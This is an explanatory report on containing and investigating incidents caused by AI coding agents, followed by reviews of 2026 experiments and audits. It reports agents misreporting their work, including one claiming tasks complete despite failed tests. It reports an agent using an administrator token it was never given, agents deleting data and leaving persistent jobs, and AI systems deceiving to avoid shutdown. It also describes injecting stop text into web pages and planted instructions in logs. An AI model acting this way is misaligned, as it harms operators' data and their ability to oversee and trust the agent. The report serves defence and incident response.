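*L* covers only the loss that a pause can still prevent. If the agent has already deleted everything it can reach, pausing it may save very little, but it would still help preserve evidence.

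Checking before pausing also has a cost. If the $200,000 loss would build up evenly over an hour, about $33,000 of it would occur during a ten-minute check, which is an expected loss of about $1,700. That is more than the pause costs, so she should pause first and check afterwards. Pausing first is usually the better choice when a pause is cheap, because agents can do a great deal in ten minutes.

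Most of these pauses will be false alarms. If each suspicion has a 5 per cent chance of being correct, 19 out of 20 pauses are unnecessary on average, but 20 pauses cost $20,000 and prevent an average of one $200,000 loss. Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one session in 1,000 goes seriously wrong, and the monitor flags 90 per cent of those sessions and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. In 100,000 sessions, it would flag 90 bad sessions and 999 harmless ones, so about 8 per cent of its alerts would be real.

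The estimates that go into the rule are unreliable. A small company has few past incidents from which to estimate *p*. If it has investigated 40 alerts and found two real problems, the observed rate is 5 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 17 per cent. *L* is no easier to estimate. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* cites a survey by the monitoring company WanAware in which nine in ten IT leaders said they could find rogue agents, but only 26 per cent thought they could measure the impact within minutes. WanAware sells software for this purpose, and the survey measured confidence rather than performance, but it suggests that many operators will have to decide before they know the impact.

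The rule still helps when one side is much larger than the other. In the example, the pause would still be worthwhile if both *p* and *L* were three times too high, because a third of 5 per cent times a third of $200,000 is about $1,100. When the two sides are close, the calculation is little help, and a deadline agreed in advance, such as OpenAI's 30 minutes for clearing an alert, is more useful than guessing again.

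An operator can also make the pause less disruptive by stopping only part of the system. Jared Phipps of the kill-switch vendor JetStream told IT Brew that halting a whole system was like closing an assembly plant because one machine had a fault. Stopping only the responsible agent requires knowing which one it is. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that organisations that can control an AI system but can't see the cause of a problem tend to take excessive measures. Good logs therefore lower *C* and help the investigation.

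The formula doesn't account for the fact that a developer who gets ten false alarms a night will eventually mute them. Requiring two matching signals before waking her would probably reduce needless alerts, and a monitor could still pause the agent after one signal. For security alerts on internet-facing systems, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) recommends automated responses that are approved in advance, narrow in scope and reversible. Pausing one agent's virtual machine meets all three conditions, but deleting the machine is not reversible.

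### Isolating every copy

The kill switch stops the agent and cuts its connections, but the developer still has to decide how many agents to isolate. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that agents may start other agents or pass tasks along in ways operators can't always see. The agent's own list of active sessions may be incomplete, so the developer should check the records of the model gateway or the provider.

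Any copy that shares a credential, memory files or a task queue with the suspected agent should stop too. Securight's *Incident Response for Agents*, an unofficial playbook, similarly advises freezing the permissions of other agents that share credentials with the affected one. At the web shop, the agent reviewing the change to the test would also stop, even if it has done nothing odd. The shop's customer service agent could keep running if it has its own credentials and no link to the other two agents.

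If the transcript and logs are intact, the developer can usually learn what the agent was trying to do from them, which is safer than letting it continue under observation. Security teams occasionally move human attackers into a sandbox to watch them, but Nelson and colleagues warn that the delay can be dangerous, because the attacker may gain more access or break into other systems, and they advise asking lawyers first. Delay is even riskier with an agent that can act faster than a person.

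### Freezing or destroying the environment

Freezing an environment means pausing its virtual machine, and destroying it means deleting the machine. Switching the machine off falls between the two.

| | Freeze | Switch off | Destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running programs and open connections | Preserved in memory | Lost | Lost |
| Files, including the local transcript | Preserved | Usually preserved | Lost unless someone has copied them |
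| Logs and jobs on other systems | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Main risk | Someone resumes the agent by mistake; memory still holds secrets | Data held only in memory disappears | Nobody can examine the environment again |

Freezing should be the default because it preserves memory, which can contain the script that was deleting orders, the address it was contacting and parts of the conversation that the harness had not yet saved. The saved copy of memory needs the same protection as any passwords it contains.

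The developer should destroy the environment only if she has copied what she needs, or if she can't reliably freeze it and continued activity would do more harm than losing the evidence. Roval AI's *When an AI agent causes harm*, an unofficial guide, uses much the same test for its most drastic level of containment. In most emergencies, she can take the less drastic step of cutting the network and revoking credentials while leaving the machine in place.

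Automatic clean-up can destroy evidence. Operators can configure containers to delete themselves when they stop, and a cloud service may replace a frozen machine because it no longer responds to health checks. Operators need to change these settings before an incident, or stopping the agent will erase its files.

If the agent was running directly on the developer's laptop, with no virtual machine to freeze, she can disconnect the laptop from the network, stop the agent's processes and leave the laptop on until someone has copied its memory. She then has to do the rest of the work on another computer.

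### Preserving the evidence

The developer should first copy the evidence that will disappear soonest, which is memory, running processes and open connections, and then copy the disk and the transcript. Logs on other systems can usually wait longer, but the developer should suspend their scheduled deletion right away and ask outside providers to keep their records. Investigators should hash each copy and work on a duplicate, so they can show later that nobody altered the original.

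She also needs the exact model version, standing instructions, list of tools and permission settings. Engineers can often reproduce a fault in ordinary software by repeating the input. But an agent may act differently even when the prompts look identical, as the Australian Signals Directorate notes, so a later run can't replace the original transcript.

Nelson and colleagues also recommend recording the response itself, and they accept a paper logbook. The developer can note that she froze the machine at 23:09 and revoked the access key at 23:14. Without those notes, an investigator may mistake her actions for the agent's, especially if both used her account. The formal evidence-handling procedures a court would expect aren't always necessary, but a possible lawsuit or prosecution is a reason to follow them from the start.

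### Replacing credentials in the right order

Nelson and colleagues list disabling breached accounts and changing passwords among the steps after containment, but don't rank them. The order matters because some credentials give access to others. If the developer changes the database password first and saves the new one in the company's secret store, a copy of the agent that still has a cloud token that can read the store can fetch the new password.

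The following order avoids this.

1. She moves to a computer that the agent has never used.
2. She revokes the credentials that could do immediate harm, here the cloud login and the new access key. This is safe even if a copy of the agent is still running, because revoking a credential doesn't issue a new one.
3. She closes the routes by which the agent could get new credentials. These include its identity at the broker, any open cloud sessions and its access to the secret store.
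4. She replaces the credentials that can issue or reset others, such as the cloud administrator's login and the password of the e-mail account that receives reset links.
5. She replaces the rest, beginning with those that could do most damage. For the web shop these are the login for the backups, the database password and the deployment token.
6. She puts each new value only where a program needs it, never in the frozen environment, and checks that the old value no longer works.

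If the service allows it, disabling the new access key is better than deleting it, because deletion may remove the record of how the key was used. Revoking the database password early would take the shop offline until she issued a new one. That may be worthwhile if the agent is still changing orders, but not if cutting off its network access has already stopped it.

The replacement list should include every credential the agent could have read. Securight gives the same advice for systems the agent had access to, even when no misuse is confirmed. Few laptops log every file read, so the agent may have read a key even if there is no record of it. Credentials that stayed with a broker are an exception if the broker's records are intact.

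### Looking for what the agent left behind

Replacing credentials does not remove a scheduled job that the agent has created. The developer should look for jobs in the laptop's scheduler, programs that run at startup, new accounts, cloud machines that nobody ordered, and SSH keys added to servers. She should also check for changes that could affect later work, including new packages in the project and edits to memory files, the agent's standing instructions, and the scripts that build and publish the shop.

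Comparing the current state with an earlier one is more reliable than searching from memory. The project's version history shows which files changed after the session began. The cloud provider's log can list everything the exposed login created. The operator can then repeat the search for anything those new accounts or keys created.

The search also has to cover systems that showed no sign of trouble. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can leave an incident running indefinitely on other machines. Rebuilding the agent's own environment from a trusted copy is usually quicker and safer than cleaning the old one. The developer should save a copy of each suspicious item before removing it.

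### Reconstructing events and checking the agent's account

The investigator can now put the records in order. After preserving the original conversation, she might also ask the agent what it did, using a copy in which it has no access to tools. Its answer is a lead to check against records the agent couldn't change. For the web shop, the comparison might look like this.

| Time | The agent's account | Independent record |
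|---|---|---|
| 22:52 | It checked the project's settings | Laptop's security log: a command opened the cloud login |
| 22:55 | No mention | Cloud log: that login created a new access key |
| 23:01 | It removed old test data | Database log: a script deleted 1,900 rows from the live orders table |
| 23:04 | All work had stopped | Proxy log: the script kept contacting the database until 23:09 |

An agent can give a false account of its actions without lying. For example, a configuration file may label the live database "test", or the conversation may contain no sign that a script is still running. A model that lacks information may also fill the gap with something plausible. But the Australian Signals Directorate says some AI systems have shown a capacity for deception, for example by misrepresenting their actions to avoid being shut down. It recommends using several independent monitoring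 systems to check agents' reports against system logs.

The agent's account of what it did can still save time, because it may mention a file that the investigator hadn't considered. But she shouldn't stop investigating something because the agent denied it, or accept the agent's statement that a credential was never exposed.

Independent records can also be hard to interpret. Clocks on different machines may disagree by several seconds or minutes, so the investigator should align the logs using an event that appears in more than one of them. An action taken under a trusted identity can look legitimate in a log, which may delay detection. If the agent worked under the developer's own account, a session number or the time of the action may be the only way to tell its commands from hers.

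The number of records can also be a problem. Rapid7 cites more than 17,000 recorded events in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 47 hours to read them once. Hugging Face's staff reportedly tried hosted AI models, but these refused parts of the analysis because the logs contained attack code, so the staff used a model on their own machines instead. Operators who plan to use AI for this should test it on realistic logs beforehand. They should also not let it run commands, because the logs may contain planted instructions.

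A model's mistake is only part of the cause of an incident. At the web shop, the mislabelled database explains why the agent chose the wrong target. But the deletion was possible only because the agent could reach a cloud login while repairing a test, and because the database accepted the deletion without delay or approval. The company can correct all three problems, but it probably can't ensure that the model never misreads a label again.

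### Restoring data and notifying people

Before restoring anything, the developer checks that the backup is undamaged and predates the deletion. She should then load it on a separate machine, extract the 1,900 missing orders and add them to the live table, because loading last night's copy over the live database would erase today's orders. Nelson and colleagues similarly advise weighing precision against speed, and they recommend checking restored systems and fixing the root cause before putting the systems back into use.

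Restoring a backup can't undo some actions. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal. Repairing that kind of harm means contacting the person who lost their place.

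Notification comes late in the sequence, but the developer should call a lawyer on the first day. The European Union's data protection law, for example, generally requires a company to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Contracts with payment services or large customers may set shorter deadlines. The first notice can state what the company knows and what it is still investigating.

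If the agent reached another organisation's system, the web shop should tell that organisation at once so that its staff can revoke access and save logs that the shop can't see. The message should include the times, network addresses and account names involved, but no working credentials. The shop should tell customers what happened to their order or data and whether they have to do anything.

### Deciding whether to resume

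The agent should return to work only when the company meets four conditions.

1. The investigators know the cause and can explain each important event in the records.
2. The agent has less access than before, and in particular can't repeat the harmful action.
3. Someone has tested the stop, including any part that failed. At the web shop this is the script that ran until 23:09.
4. A named person has approved the restart in writing and accepts the remaining risk.

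A few successful runs aren't enough to meet the first condition. A fault that appears in one run out of 20 has about a 60 per cent chance of not showing up in ten test runs. It takes 59 clean runs, under conditions that resemble real work, to be 95 per cent confident that the fault occurs in fewer than one run in 20. Removing the agent's access to the cloud login gives better protection than test runs.

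If investigators can't find the cause because records are missing, the company has to assume the behaviour may recur. It could reasonably let the agent work on a copy of the project with invented data and no outside connections, where a recurrence would do little harm. Giving the agent live access again would be hard to justify.

Someone other than the person with the most urgent deadline should approve the restart. The approval should state which permissions the agent has, what would trigger another pause and when somebody will review the decision. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends validating performance, safety and compliance before putting a system back into use. It also makes sense to bring the agent back gradually, for instance by having it work on a test copy for a week before it may upload changes again. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that operators keep evaluating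 an agent to decide when to give it more independence and when to give it less.

Nelson and colleagues ask for a report on the incident, the response and the lessons, but advise sharing lessons as soon as anyone identifies them, even before recovery is finished. For example, the developers of the web shop's other projects need to know tonight if those projects contain the same mislabelled database.

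A false alarm takes much less work. If a colleague confirms creating the access key, and the records show that the agent opened the cloud login during an ordinary search of the folder, the developer can resume work within minutes. She should still move the login out of the agent's reach, and replace it if its contents entered the conversation. She should also add the alert to the company's tally, because the next estimate of *p* depends on it.

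## What controlled tests show

Much of the case for these safeguards rests on engineering reasoning. In 2026, researchers ran controlled tests of parts of it. Most of these tests are small, and several were run by people testing their own product.

### A credential vault

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested Corvic Security Vault, a credential broker that their company makes. On 27 September 2026, they ran probes in the sandbox where an agent's code normally runs. The probes called services that the vault had logins for and searched for the credentials wherever an agent might find them.

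One of the two authorised calls succeeded. GitHub returned the identity of the logged-in account, although the code that made the request held no credential. The other call, to an economic data service, failed because the vault sent the key in a header and the service expects it in the web address. No secret leaked. The researchers report that all 16 probes had the expected security outcome. They scored whether connections worked separately, so the failed call doesn't affect that result.

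The search found no credentials in the 20 environment variables or in 12 places where credential files are often stored. Among unrelated destinations, three websites that repeat back whatever a program sends them showed no credentials, and OpenAI's API rejected the probes' calls as unauthenticated, even while the GitHub connection was active.

The researchers chose the probes in advance, so the test doesn't show what an overeager or hijacked model would try. They searched for known credential formats and could have missed credentials in unfamiliar ones. They didn't test redirects, in which an approved site passes a request on to another address. They also didn't verify how the vault encrypts credentials or whether its logs are complete.

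The paper's own risk ratings multiply likelihood by impact, each on a scale of 1 to 5. With a vault, the rating for a secret pasted into a prompt falls from 25 to 4, but the rating for a connection with too many rights falls only from 20 to 15, and prompt injection still scores 12. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they fit the confused deputy problem, which hiding a credential doesn't solve.

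### A sandbox without administrator rights

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) builds a sandbox from features that any Linux user can turn on. One of them, Landlock, limits the files and network ports a process may use. Another, seccomp, filters the requests that programs make to the core of the operating system. The core enforces rules that are known in advance, such as which folders a command may read. A small supervising program handles decisions that depend on what the command is doing at that moment, such as which address it is contacting.

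Sandlock passed all ten checks that Wang and Zheng ran. For example, it blocked reads and writes outside the permitted folders and a connection to a host not on the allow-list, while permitted reads and connections worked. It also enforced limits on memory and the number of processes. These checks show that the rules take effect, but nobody tried to break out of the sandbox.

Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of each command, and Docker took roughly 44 times as long as Sandlock to start and finish the same small command. An agent that runs 200 short commands would lose about one second with Sandlock and about 50 seconds with a new Docker container for each one. Redis, a database program, ran about as fast inside Sandlock as outside it. The measurements come from one workstation, but they suggest that speed is a weak reason to leave an agent's commands unconfined.

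Sandlock isn't designed to protect against flaws in the operating system's kernel or programs that deliberately exhaust the machine's shared resources. Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine when hostile users share a computer. Sandlock can discard a command's changes to files but can't undo network requests the command has already sent. It needs Linux 6.12 or later and won't run with weaker protection on older versions.

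### A rules file compared with a gate

Written instructions don't enforce anything, but they might still change what agents do. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave small programming jobs to Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode (an open-source agent, here running a DeepSeek model). Each job offered a forbidden shortcut, such as a destructive administrative command. Some runs had a one-page rules file, some had a neutral file of similar length, and some had neither. Dhuri published the hypotheses and analysis code beforehand and judged the outcomes from records the agents couldn't change.

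Some runs were supposed to have a gate (a filter between the agent and a simulated service), and others were supposed to have none. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, every run with the rules file and every run with no file had the gate. The table covers the three kinds of shortcut that involved this service.

| | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate in front of the service | Yes | Yes | No |
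| Runs with a forbidden request | 3 of 45 | 2 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
| OpenCode runs in which a token it had found reached the service | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests. The difference between three attempts and two is far too small to show whether the rules file helped. The last row is more suggestive, since the neutral file made little difference and the rules file told agents never to use a credential they hadn't received for the task. Even so, OpenCode broke that rule in one run. It sent seven requests to a destructive command, one of them with an administrator's token from a backup file, and only the gate stopped them.

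The rules file also unexpectedly lowered Codex CLI's score. The agent passed 99 per cent of Dhuri's hidden tests without the file and 68 per cent with it, because it applied one of the rules to parts of the program where the task didn't require it. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it reported the task complete although it had failed most of the hidden tests. The other agents' scores barely changed. Dhuri had turned off the products' own permission prompts, so the results don't show how agents behave with them on.

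### Secrets in output and records

The same experiment accidentally tested secret exposure. Dhuri's software left real API keys for four model providers in every agent's environment. In one run, OpenCode listed its environment variables and printed all four keys. No agent used another provider's key, but in an ordinary session the printed keys would be in the transcript.

Downloaded skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that give an agent a new ability, can print secrets too. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) searched the code of a public registry for skills that might print a credential. The researchers read all 433 cases where nearby code supported the suspicion and confirmed 22. They then ran four suspected leaks and reproduced three. The paper cites earlier work by Chen and colleagues, who ran skills from another registry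 and confirmed 352 leaks among 17,022 skills. The registries differ, but running the code also reveals secrets that exist only while a program is running, which a code search can't find.

Ordinary secret scanners offer little protection here. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that they look for secrets in code, not in output that enters the model's conversation. A secret can also leak from a log much later. In one of the 146 data-leak tasks in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), the user asks an agent to read its own recent tool logs, and the agent may repeat the credentials recorded there. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a research review, still reports a lack of benchmarks that measure leaks in realistic development work.

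The tests in *LLM-Redactor* (2026) confirm how much redaction filters depend on data having a fixed format. A filter that only matched patterns caught every Amazon access key and token of a common type, but missed every password and host name. Software that recognises names cut the leak rate for people's names to about 12 per cent, but about 80 per cent of employee numbers still got through.

In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) tested redaction in his own system for recording agent sessions. He had to withdraw his first result because the test data contained no secrets of the kind the filter was designed to find. With new data, the filter removed all 14 types of planted credential but also destroyed three of nine harmless values that looked like secrets. After a repair, it left all nine intact. The result shows that the filter finds the formats it was written for, but gives little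 evidence about formats nobody anticipated.

Worse, Seyedkazemi Ardebili found during his evaluation that an early version left the entries for network calls, file changes and human approvals empty in every recorded session, without showing an error. He noticed only because he compared each record with a list of what it should contain. Operators could run a similar check by having an agent change a file and contact an approved host, then looking for both entries in the log.

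### Harmless requests and destructive commands

Dhuri's agents made no successful destructive call, but in that test the destructive command was clearly a shortcut. Ordinary wording can also lead to deletion. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) searched specifically for harmless requests that led agents to do damage on a computer. In 31 cases, about 36 per cent of the total, the request favoured a tidy result, with phrases such as "clean up" or "only the final version", and the agent deleted or overwrote the originals. In another six, the request was for a clean starting point, and the agent cleared whole areas.

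These percentages describe cases in which harm occurred, so they don't measure how often a request to tidy up causes harm. They still show which kinds of request to avoid. For example, "Remove the temporary files in this folder and keep everything else" is safer than "clean up when you're done". The study also describes agents that set up endless loops or scheduled jobs that kept running.

### Stopping an agent

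Khan found that human approval, which is meant to hold back irreversible actions, can fail to stop some of them. Five of the six frameworks he tested can pause for approval before an action, but in all five the pause stopped only the branch of work that requested it. If the web shop's agent requests approval to delete old orders and, in the same step, e-mails customers about it, the deletion waits for the developer's answer but the e-mail goes out immediately. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one framework, all 577 actions in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause, while none of the 694 actions in later steps did.

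When real models chose the actions, 215 of 1,200 runs (about 18 per cent) leaked in this way. The rate in everyday use may be much lower, because the models made their changes one at a time on a public benchmark of customer service tasks. Khan's own external gate prevented these leaks in every framework, provided every action passed through it.

Stop commands in a single harness can also be unreliable. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes tests of whether a stop prevents new commands and model requests, withdraws open requests for approval and halts helper agents. One of these tests failed once in ten runs, and nobody found the cause. A single stop drill would have a 90% chance of missing a fault that occurs in one run out of ten, so operators should repeat the drill several times.

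*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) examines the much harder problem of stopping a malicious agent that belongs to somebody else. A website's owner controls neither the agent's model nor the machine it runs on, and can only put text on a page and hope the agent stops after reading it. The paper's benchmark, KILLBENCH, covers eight kinds of harmful task, including harassment, misinformation and the collection of personal data. The agents ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4, Qwen3.6 and a Qwen model without its safety training.

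On average, the two most effective kinds of text stopped slightly under half of the agents that hadn't already refused the task. Success rates ranged from close to zero to close to 100 per cent, depending on the combination of agent and text. They fell sharply when the agent's own instructions told it to ignore such messages. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers made sure that every agent saw the text. The researchers also ran each combination only once and tested only agents that browse the web.

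The text also stopped legitimate agents. An agent running on GPT-5.2 completed about 79 per cent of a set of harmless tasks without the text, but only 22 per cent and less than 1 per cent with the two most effective kinds.

KILLBENCH has little bearing on an operator's own switch, because an operator can freeze the machine and revoke the credentials whether or not the model cooperates. It is relevant to typing "stop" into the conversation, which also depends on the model's compliance. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a more direct test of this, which inserts a stop request at a chosen point in a recorded session. The agent can stop, postpone, refuse or ask for proof that the request is genuine.

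### The missing test

Of these safeguards, only incident response lacks a good controlled test. Nobody appears to have staged an incident involving an operator's own agent and measured how well people contain it, preserve the evidence and replace the credentials.

The closest experiments test automated responders. *OpenSec* (2026) gave four AI models 40 simulated security incidents each. GPT-5.2 acted to contain the threat in all 40, but in 33 it took at least one wrong action, such as acting against a harmless target. It had looked up trusted evidence about the target before only 37.5 per cent of its containment actions. This supports the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to keep automatic responses narrow and reversible. *AIR* (2026) tested an automated system that detects an agent's harmful action, contains it and writes a rule against repeating it, and reports robust results for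 a coding agent.

NovaFabric has a mode that replays a recorded session using the model's stored answers, but in its tests the replay sent the session's tool calls to live systems. An investigator who replayed the session that deleted the web shop's orders could delete more of them, so a replay should run only in an environment with no outside connections.

A useful experiment would stage the same incident for two groups of operators, give only one group a written procedure, and compare how long each group took to stop the agent and how much evidence survived. The experiment would cost little compared with most security research, and the stop drill already includes most of what is needed to run it.

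### Working when correctly configured

The vault, Sandlock and the external gates all worked as intended in the tests. None of the experiments measured how often operators set such tools up correctly. If a sandbox blocks every forbidden action but runs in only 60 per cent of sessions, it does not protect the other 40 per cent.

The experimenters' own mistakes suggest that setting these tools up correctly is hard. Kenney and colleagues had the wrong settings for one of the two services they called, and Dhuri left four keys where every agent could read them. In a separate test, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's server confirmed 41,774 uploads but stored none of them. All of these researchers were specialists who were checking their work closely. We can't estimate an error rate for everyone else from three examples. That would require inspecting the software and settings that people actually use.

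## What audits of agent software and stored files show

An audit examines software as it is, including its source code, default settings and the files it leaves on disk, while an experiment makes something happen and measures the result. If an audit finds the developer's deployment token in a file that every account on her laptop can read, the token is exposed. The audit doesn't show that anyone has read the file, or how often such files lead to theft.

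### Faults in a local agent's own code

In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (June 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues audited the source code of OpenClaw, one of the personal assistants that Pirch and colleagues surveyed. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and can use the shell, the browser, stored passwords and messaging apps. The paper mentions Nanobot and PicoClaw as similar programs but does not audit them.

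The researchers started from the 602 security advisories (public notices of weaknesses) that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, nearly six a day. They could recover and scan the faulty code for 446 of them. The advisories rate 12 of these 446 weaknesses as critical, 134 as high, 250 as medium and 50 as low. The table shows some of the most common kinds.

| Kind of weakness | Advisories | What goes wrong |
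|---|---|---|
| Authorisation bypass | 77 | The program allows something the caller has no right to do |
| Path traversal | 31 | A file name leads outside the permitted folder |
| Command injection | 30 | Text that should be data becomes part of a command |
| Request forgery | 20 | The program contacts an address it should have refused |
| Missing authorisation | 18 | The program doesn't check the caller's rights at all |
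| Incomplete block list | 16 | A list of forbidden items omits one that belongs on it |
| Symbolic links | 15 | A link inside the permitted folder points outside it |

These seven kinds make up fewer than half of the 446, which fall into 84 classes. Most of the classes are familiar from ordinary software, and none of them requires the model to misbehave. In one advisory, for example, OpenClaw copied the name of the working folder into the model's standing instructions without checking it.

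The number of advisories is a poor measure of how unsafe OpenClaw is compared with other agents. Advisories cover only weaknesses that someone has found and disclosed, so a popular open-source project with many reviewers will have more advisories than a closed product that few outsiders can inspect.

Zhang and colleagues describe how a request to OpenClaw passes through several parts of the program, including ones that build the prompt, load skills and check permissions. They say each part runs with the user's full rights on the computer, as the whole agent does. They describe this as a property of local agents in general and did not test it.

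A fault in any part can therefore affect everything the user can access. This includes faults in the permission check, which is part of the same program and gives no protection if it runs too late or checks the wrong path. A harness's deny rules also depend on the harness's code being correct. This is a good reason to run the whole agent in a separate account, a container or a virtual machine, even when its own permission settings look strict.

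### How much a code scan can find

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether Semgrep and CodeQL, two widely used programs that automatically search source code for risky patterns, could find such weaknesses. With their standard rules, Semgrep found 21.7 per cent of the weaknesses in a test set of 217 advisories, CodeQL found 13.8 per cent, and the two together found 31.3 per cent. The researchers then added rules for agents, which they had written using only advisories published before April. This raised the figures to 66.8 and 75.1 per cent.

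A scanner got credit for any warning in a file that the repair later changed, even if the warning was about something else. Even with this generous scoring, the improved rules missed between a quarter and a third of the known weaknesses.

False alarms were a bigger problem. On OpenClaw's code as of 5 June, the two scanners with the new rules produced 3,473 and 3,756 warnings. One reviewer checked 25 warnings from each scanner and confirmed three in each sample, or 12 per cent. At five minutes per warning, one person would need about 290 hours to check the 3,473. The samples were small and spread across the rules, so applying the 12 per cent rate to all the warnings would not reliably estimate the number of real faults. One of the six confirmed warnings came from a rule that looks for sandboxes turned off by default.

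An operator who scans an agent before installing it can find some faults, but a clean result would be weak evidence that the agent is safe. The audit also didn't cover problems that appear only while the program runs, or whether OpenClaw's logs are trustworthy.

### Keys in readable files

An agent works with services such as databases through connectors (MCP servers), which usually need a credential. In April 2025, *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, by the security company Trail of Bits, reported that many connectors kept long-lived keys in plain text on the user's computer. Its examples included the official connectors for GitLab, Google Maps and Postgres databases.

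Some users put the keys in a configuration file. On macOS, every account on the computer could read the file that Claude Desktop used for this. Other users typed keys into the conversation, which the application then saved. Trail of Bits found that the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf saved their conversation logs in files that every account could read. A community-made connector for Figma, a design program, accepted the key in the conversation and then wrote it to a file that other accounts could read and, on some computers, change.

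Even when a file's own permissions let other accounts read it, a restricted parent folder can keep them out. Limiting a file to its owner doesn't protect it from an agent that runs under the owner's account. The Trail of Bits report gives examples without counts, so it shows that the practice had spread to well-known products, but not how many users it affected.

Some of this had improved by May 2026. Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026) reviewed 14 AI tools on Windows, macOS and Linux. Several now used the keychain, the operating system's encrypted store for passwords.

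| Tool | Where Netwrix found credentials |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Its login is in the keychain on macOS, and in a plain-text file on Linux and Windows |
| Claude Desktop | Its login is in the keychain on macOS; connector keys are often in a plain-text configuration file |
| GitHub Copilot | In the keychain, or in a plain-text file on Linux computers that lack one |
| Continue.dev | Model keys are in a plain-text configuration file by default |
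| Cline | Model keys are in the editor's encrypted store; connector keys are in a plain-text file |

On Linux, only the user's own account can open Claude Code's login file. But on Windows computers that run Linux programs through Microsoft's WSL, the default settings can let every account on the Linux side read the Windows copy of that file. If a Cline user has turned on settings synchronisation in the editor, the editor uploads the connector keys in Cline's file to the cloud.

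Claude Desktop's configuration file was still often readable by every account on macOS a year after Trail of Bits described the problem. Netwrix also lists Cursor's open conversation logs as a known issue, though it may be repeating the earlier finding.

According to Netwrix, any program running under the user's account can access the encryption key for the editor's encrypted store. The store therefore helps if someone steals a disk, but offers little protection from an agent that can run programs as the user.

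Netwrix sells security software, and its article urges readers to run AIHound, its own scanner for such files. Users can easily check the storage locations in the article, but the risk ratings are the company's opinion. Netwrix first cites the security company Trend Micro as reporting that 48 per cent of 19,402 connectors recommend storing credentials in plain text, but later writes that almost half of connectors do store them that way. The later claim is an overstatement, because some users will have ignored the recommendation.

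Codex can keep both its own login and its connectors' logins in the keychain. OpenAI published a setting for connector logins in its account of how its staff use Codex. The setting covers connectors that use OAuth, a login method that can give a program a limited, short-lived token instead of the user's permanent key. The MCP standard has supported OAuth since March 2025, but the service behind the connector has to support it too. If it doesn't, the user still needs a permanent key and somewhere to keep it.

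For those keys, Anthropic advises users to write the name of an environment variable in the configuration file instead of the key itself. Claude Code looks up the value when it starts the connector. This keeps the key out of a file that the developer might share with colleagues, but the key is in her terminal's environment, where a program may copy it to another file.

### Transcripts and shell snapshots on disk

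Claude Code saves its transcripts as plain text in `.claude/projects` in the user's home directory. According to Anthropic, a transcript may include the instruction files that Claude Code loaded, such as CLAUDE.md, so a key written in those files could also end up in the transcript.

The `.claude` folder can also hold Claude Code's login credentials. A developer who copies the whole folder to a new computer, or attaches it to a support request, may pass on those credentials along with her old sessions.

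An organisation can close some of the gaps in the 30-day deletion of transcripts by setting the retention period centrally. Claude Code then applies that period to transcripts from its desktop app as well, even when a user's settings file contains errors. Administrators can also then check whether each machine is deleting the transcripts.

A shell snapshot is a less obvious copy. When a person opens a terminal, the shell loads shortcuts and environment variables from start-up files. An agent may run hundreds of commands, and loading these files each time is slow, so some harnesses save the result once and reuse it. OpenAI introduced this in Codex with the change *feat: POSIX unification and snapshot sessions*. According to its note, Codex stores the snapshot in a file in its `.codex` folder and loads it before every command. The change also fixed a fault that had left some variables missing.

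According to Vaughan's *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot*, Codex saves almost every variable in these files. He cites two July 2026 reports in Codex's public issue tracker that the code leaves out only two variables, those for the current and previous folders. Passwords, cloud keys and database connection strings go into the snapshot as plain text. Codex's filter for names containing KEY, SECRET or TOKEN applies to the commands it starts, not to the snapshot.

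OpenAI's records support part of this account. A March code change, described in Hurd (2026), *fix(core) shell_snapshot multiline exports*, fixed how snapshots handle environment variables with multiline values, which shows that snapshots contain environment variables. The claim about the two exclusions comes from the issue reports. One report proposed a patch to omit variables with names typical of credentials, but OpenAI had not adopted it when Vaughan wrote.

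His account also leaves it unclear whether the filter works. He writes that Codex loads the saved variables into every command, but also that the filter keeps commands from using them. The filter would have no effect if loading the snapshot restored the variables it had removed.

The developer can check both points on her own version without risking a real secret. She sets a variable called `TEST_TOKEN` to a made-up value, starts a session and searches the `.codex` folder for that value. If it's there, Codex has saved it. Then she asks the agent to run a command that prints "set" or "not set" for the variable. If the command prints "set", the filter isn't protecting the variable.

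If the snapshot contains secrets, she can remove them from the start-up files and delete the old snapshots. She can also turn the snapshot feature off, according to OpenAI's *Config basics*, though this may slow repeated commands. Vaughan suggests restricting the folder to the user's own account, which keeps other people out but not the agent.

Claude Code also keeps a folder of shell snapshots. Its purge command doesn't delete them because they don't belong to any one project, so someone who purges a project after a leak has to check that folder separately.

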